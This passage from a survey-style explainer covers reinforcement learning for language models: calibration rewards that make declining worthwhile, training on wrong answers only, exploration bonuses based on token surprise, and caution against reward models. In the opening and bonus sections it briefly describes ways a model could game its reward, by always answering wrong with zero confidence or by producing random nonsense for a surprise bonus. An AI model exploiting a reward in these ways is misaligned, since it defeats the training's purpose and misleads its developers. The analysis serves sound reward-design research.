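The first term removes an incentive to give wrong answers. Without it, a model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by always being wrong and reporting 0. With the first term, the model that reports 0.4 earns 1.56 on average.

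With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5B model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The method works because mistakes made in training do no harm outside it. It would not suit a robot learning beside a cliff, which must be cautious from the start.

#### Changing the threshold

Another approach is to state the threshold in the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) told a model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t) to match. The model's refusal rate did not change with t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method intended to make a model adjust its decisions to a stated threshold.

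*TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for declining to answer with the share of the model's attempts that succeed. Declining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. The threshold for answering stays at 0.5, but the model loses more reward by declining an easy question or guessing at a hard one.

### Training on successes or failures alone

Penalties can also make a model's answers more varied. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They trained one version only to make its right answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely.

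The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set of 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
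| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Learning only from right answers improved the model's first attempts but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. Learning only from wrong answers avoided that reduction and improved first attempts almost as much, or slightly more on MATH. At 256 attempts, the AIME differences amount to few problems, since each is worth 3.3 points, but the gap on MATH is large enough to take seriously.

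Zhu and colleagues report that training only by punishing wrong answers helped at first, but performance declined after hundreds of steps. It did not decline when right answers kept a small weight in training.

#### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways. It chooses A, which is wrong, with a probability of 50 per cent. It chooses B with 30 per cent and C with 20 per cent, and both of these are right. Each update changes the internal scores behind these probabilities. If the model samples A and training punishes it, the scores change in proportion to

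- −P(A) × (1 − P(A)) for A
- +P(A) × P(B) for B
- +P(A) × P(C) for C

After one large update, A falls to 41 per cent, B rises to 36 and C to 23. If the model instead samples B and training rewards it, B rises to 37 per cent, while A falls to 44 and C to 19, even though C is correct. Repeated rewards for B can eliminate C.

Punishing an answer therefore shifts probability towards other answers that the model was already fairly likely to give. An answer with a probability of one in a million gains almost nothing.

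A punished agent in a grid world also shifts probability to other actions, but some of those actions keep it in a corner where nothing punishes it, so it can freeze there. The language model in the mathematics experiment could not avoid punishment this way, because the training program chose the problems and penalized every response except a right answer.

A model that can decline for a reward of 0 has an option that is never punished. If C in the example were "I don't know", every penalty on A would raise the probability of C, and no penalty would ever lower it. Whether punishment broadens or narrows behaviour therefore depends largely on whether the model has such an option.

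Later work tries to preserve variety more directly. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training helped more on problems where a model's wrong answers differed. Its method increases the penalty when the wrong answers are all the same. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) spreads the reward more evenly among different right answers.

### Paying for unusual answers

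Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added an exploration bonus to language-model training. They first tried counting similar solutions, but most solutions looked alike to the program that grouped them, so the counts meant little. They then used the average surprise of the model's own tokens:

bonus = ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × average surprise)

Here α sets the scale of the surprise and κ caps the bonus. If ω is 1 and κ is 3, a very unusual right answer earns 1.33 and a very unusual wrong one earns −0.67. Random words are highly surprising, so without the cap a model could earn a large bonus for nonsense, much as an agent can by watching a noisy television. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about rewarding novelty token by token.

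Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. They also varied how ω changed during training.

| Bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls steadily | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

The constant bonus gave no average gain. The variety of the model's outputs kept fluctuating, and Dai and colleagues say that training failed to converge. This result is the closest match here to an agent that never settles. The best bonus schedule gained a modest 2.4 points. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared under ordinary training.

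A second bonus used the disagreement among several value estimates. With 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent. The bonus shrank as training went on. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting it matches a count-based bonus.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the task reward worsened results, and uses separately trained explorer models instead. With random network distillation as the bonus, this method averaged 48.9 per cent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6 for the baseline. Training the baseline for four times as many steps raised its average to 47.3, so about half of the gain may come from extra training. This separation of novelty from reward resembles Morere and Ramos's use of different value estimates for the two.

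### From curiosity to caution

The link with classical exploration is closest for language-model agents that take several actions in an environment, because these agents have states in the ordinary sense. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent for observations that give it no new information. This penalty acts as an exploration bonus because it discourages the agent from staying in familiar states.

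*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explicitly compares novelty and caution. It studies a method in which a language model writes several answers and a second model, trained to predict quality, picks the best. The second model can badly overrate an answer unlike those it was trained on. The paper measures unfamiliarity by the prediction error used in random network distillation, but treats a high error as a reason to avoid an answer.

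This applies anti-exploration to text. As in the braking car example, it can reject the best option because it is unfamiliar.
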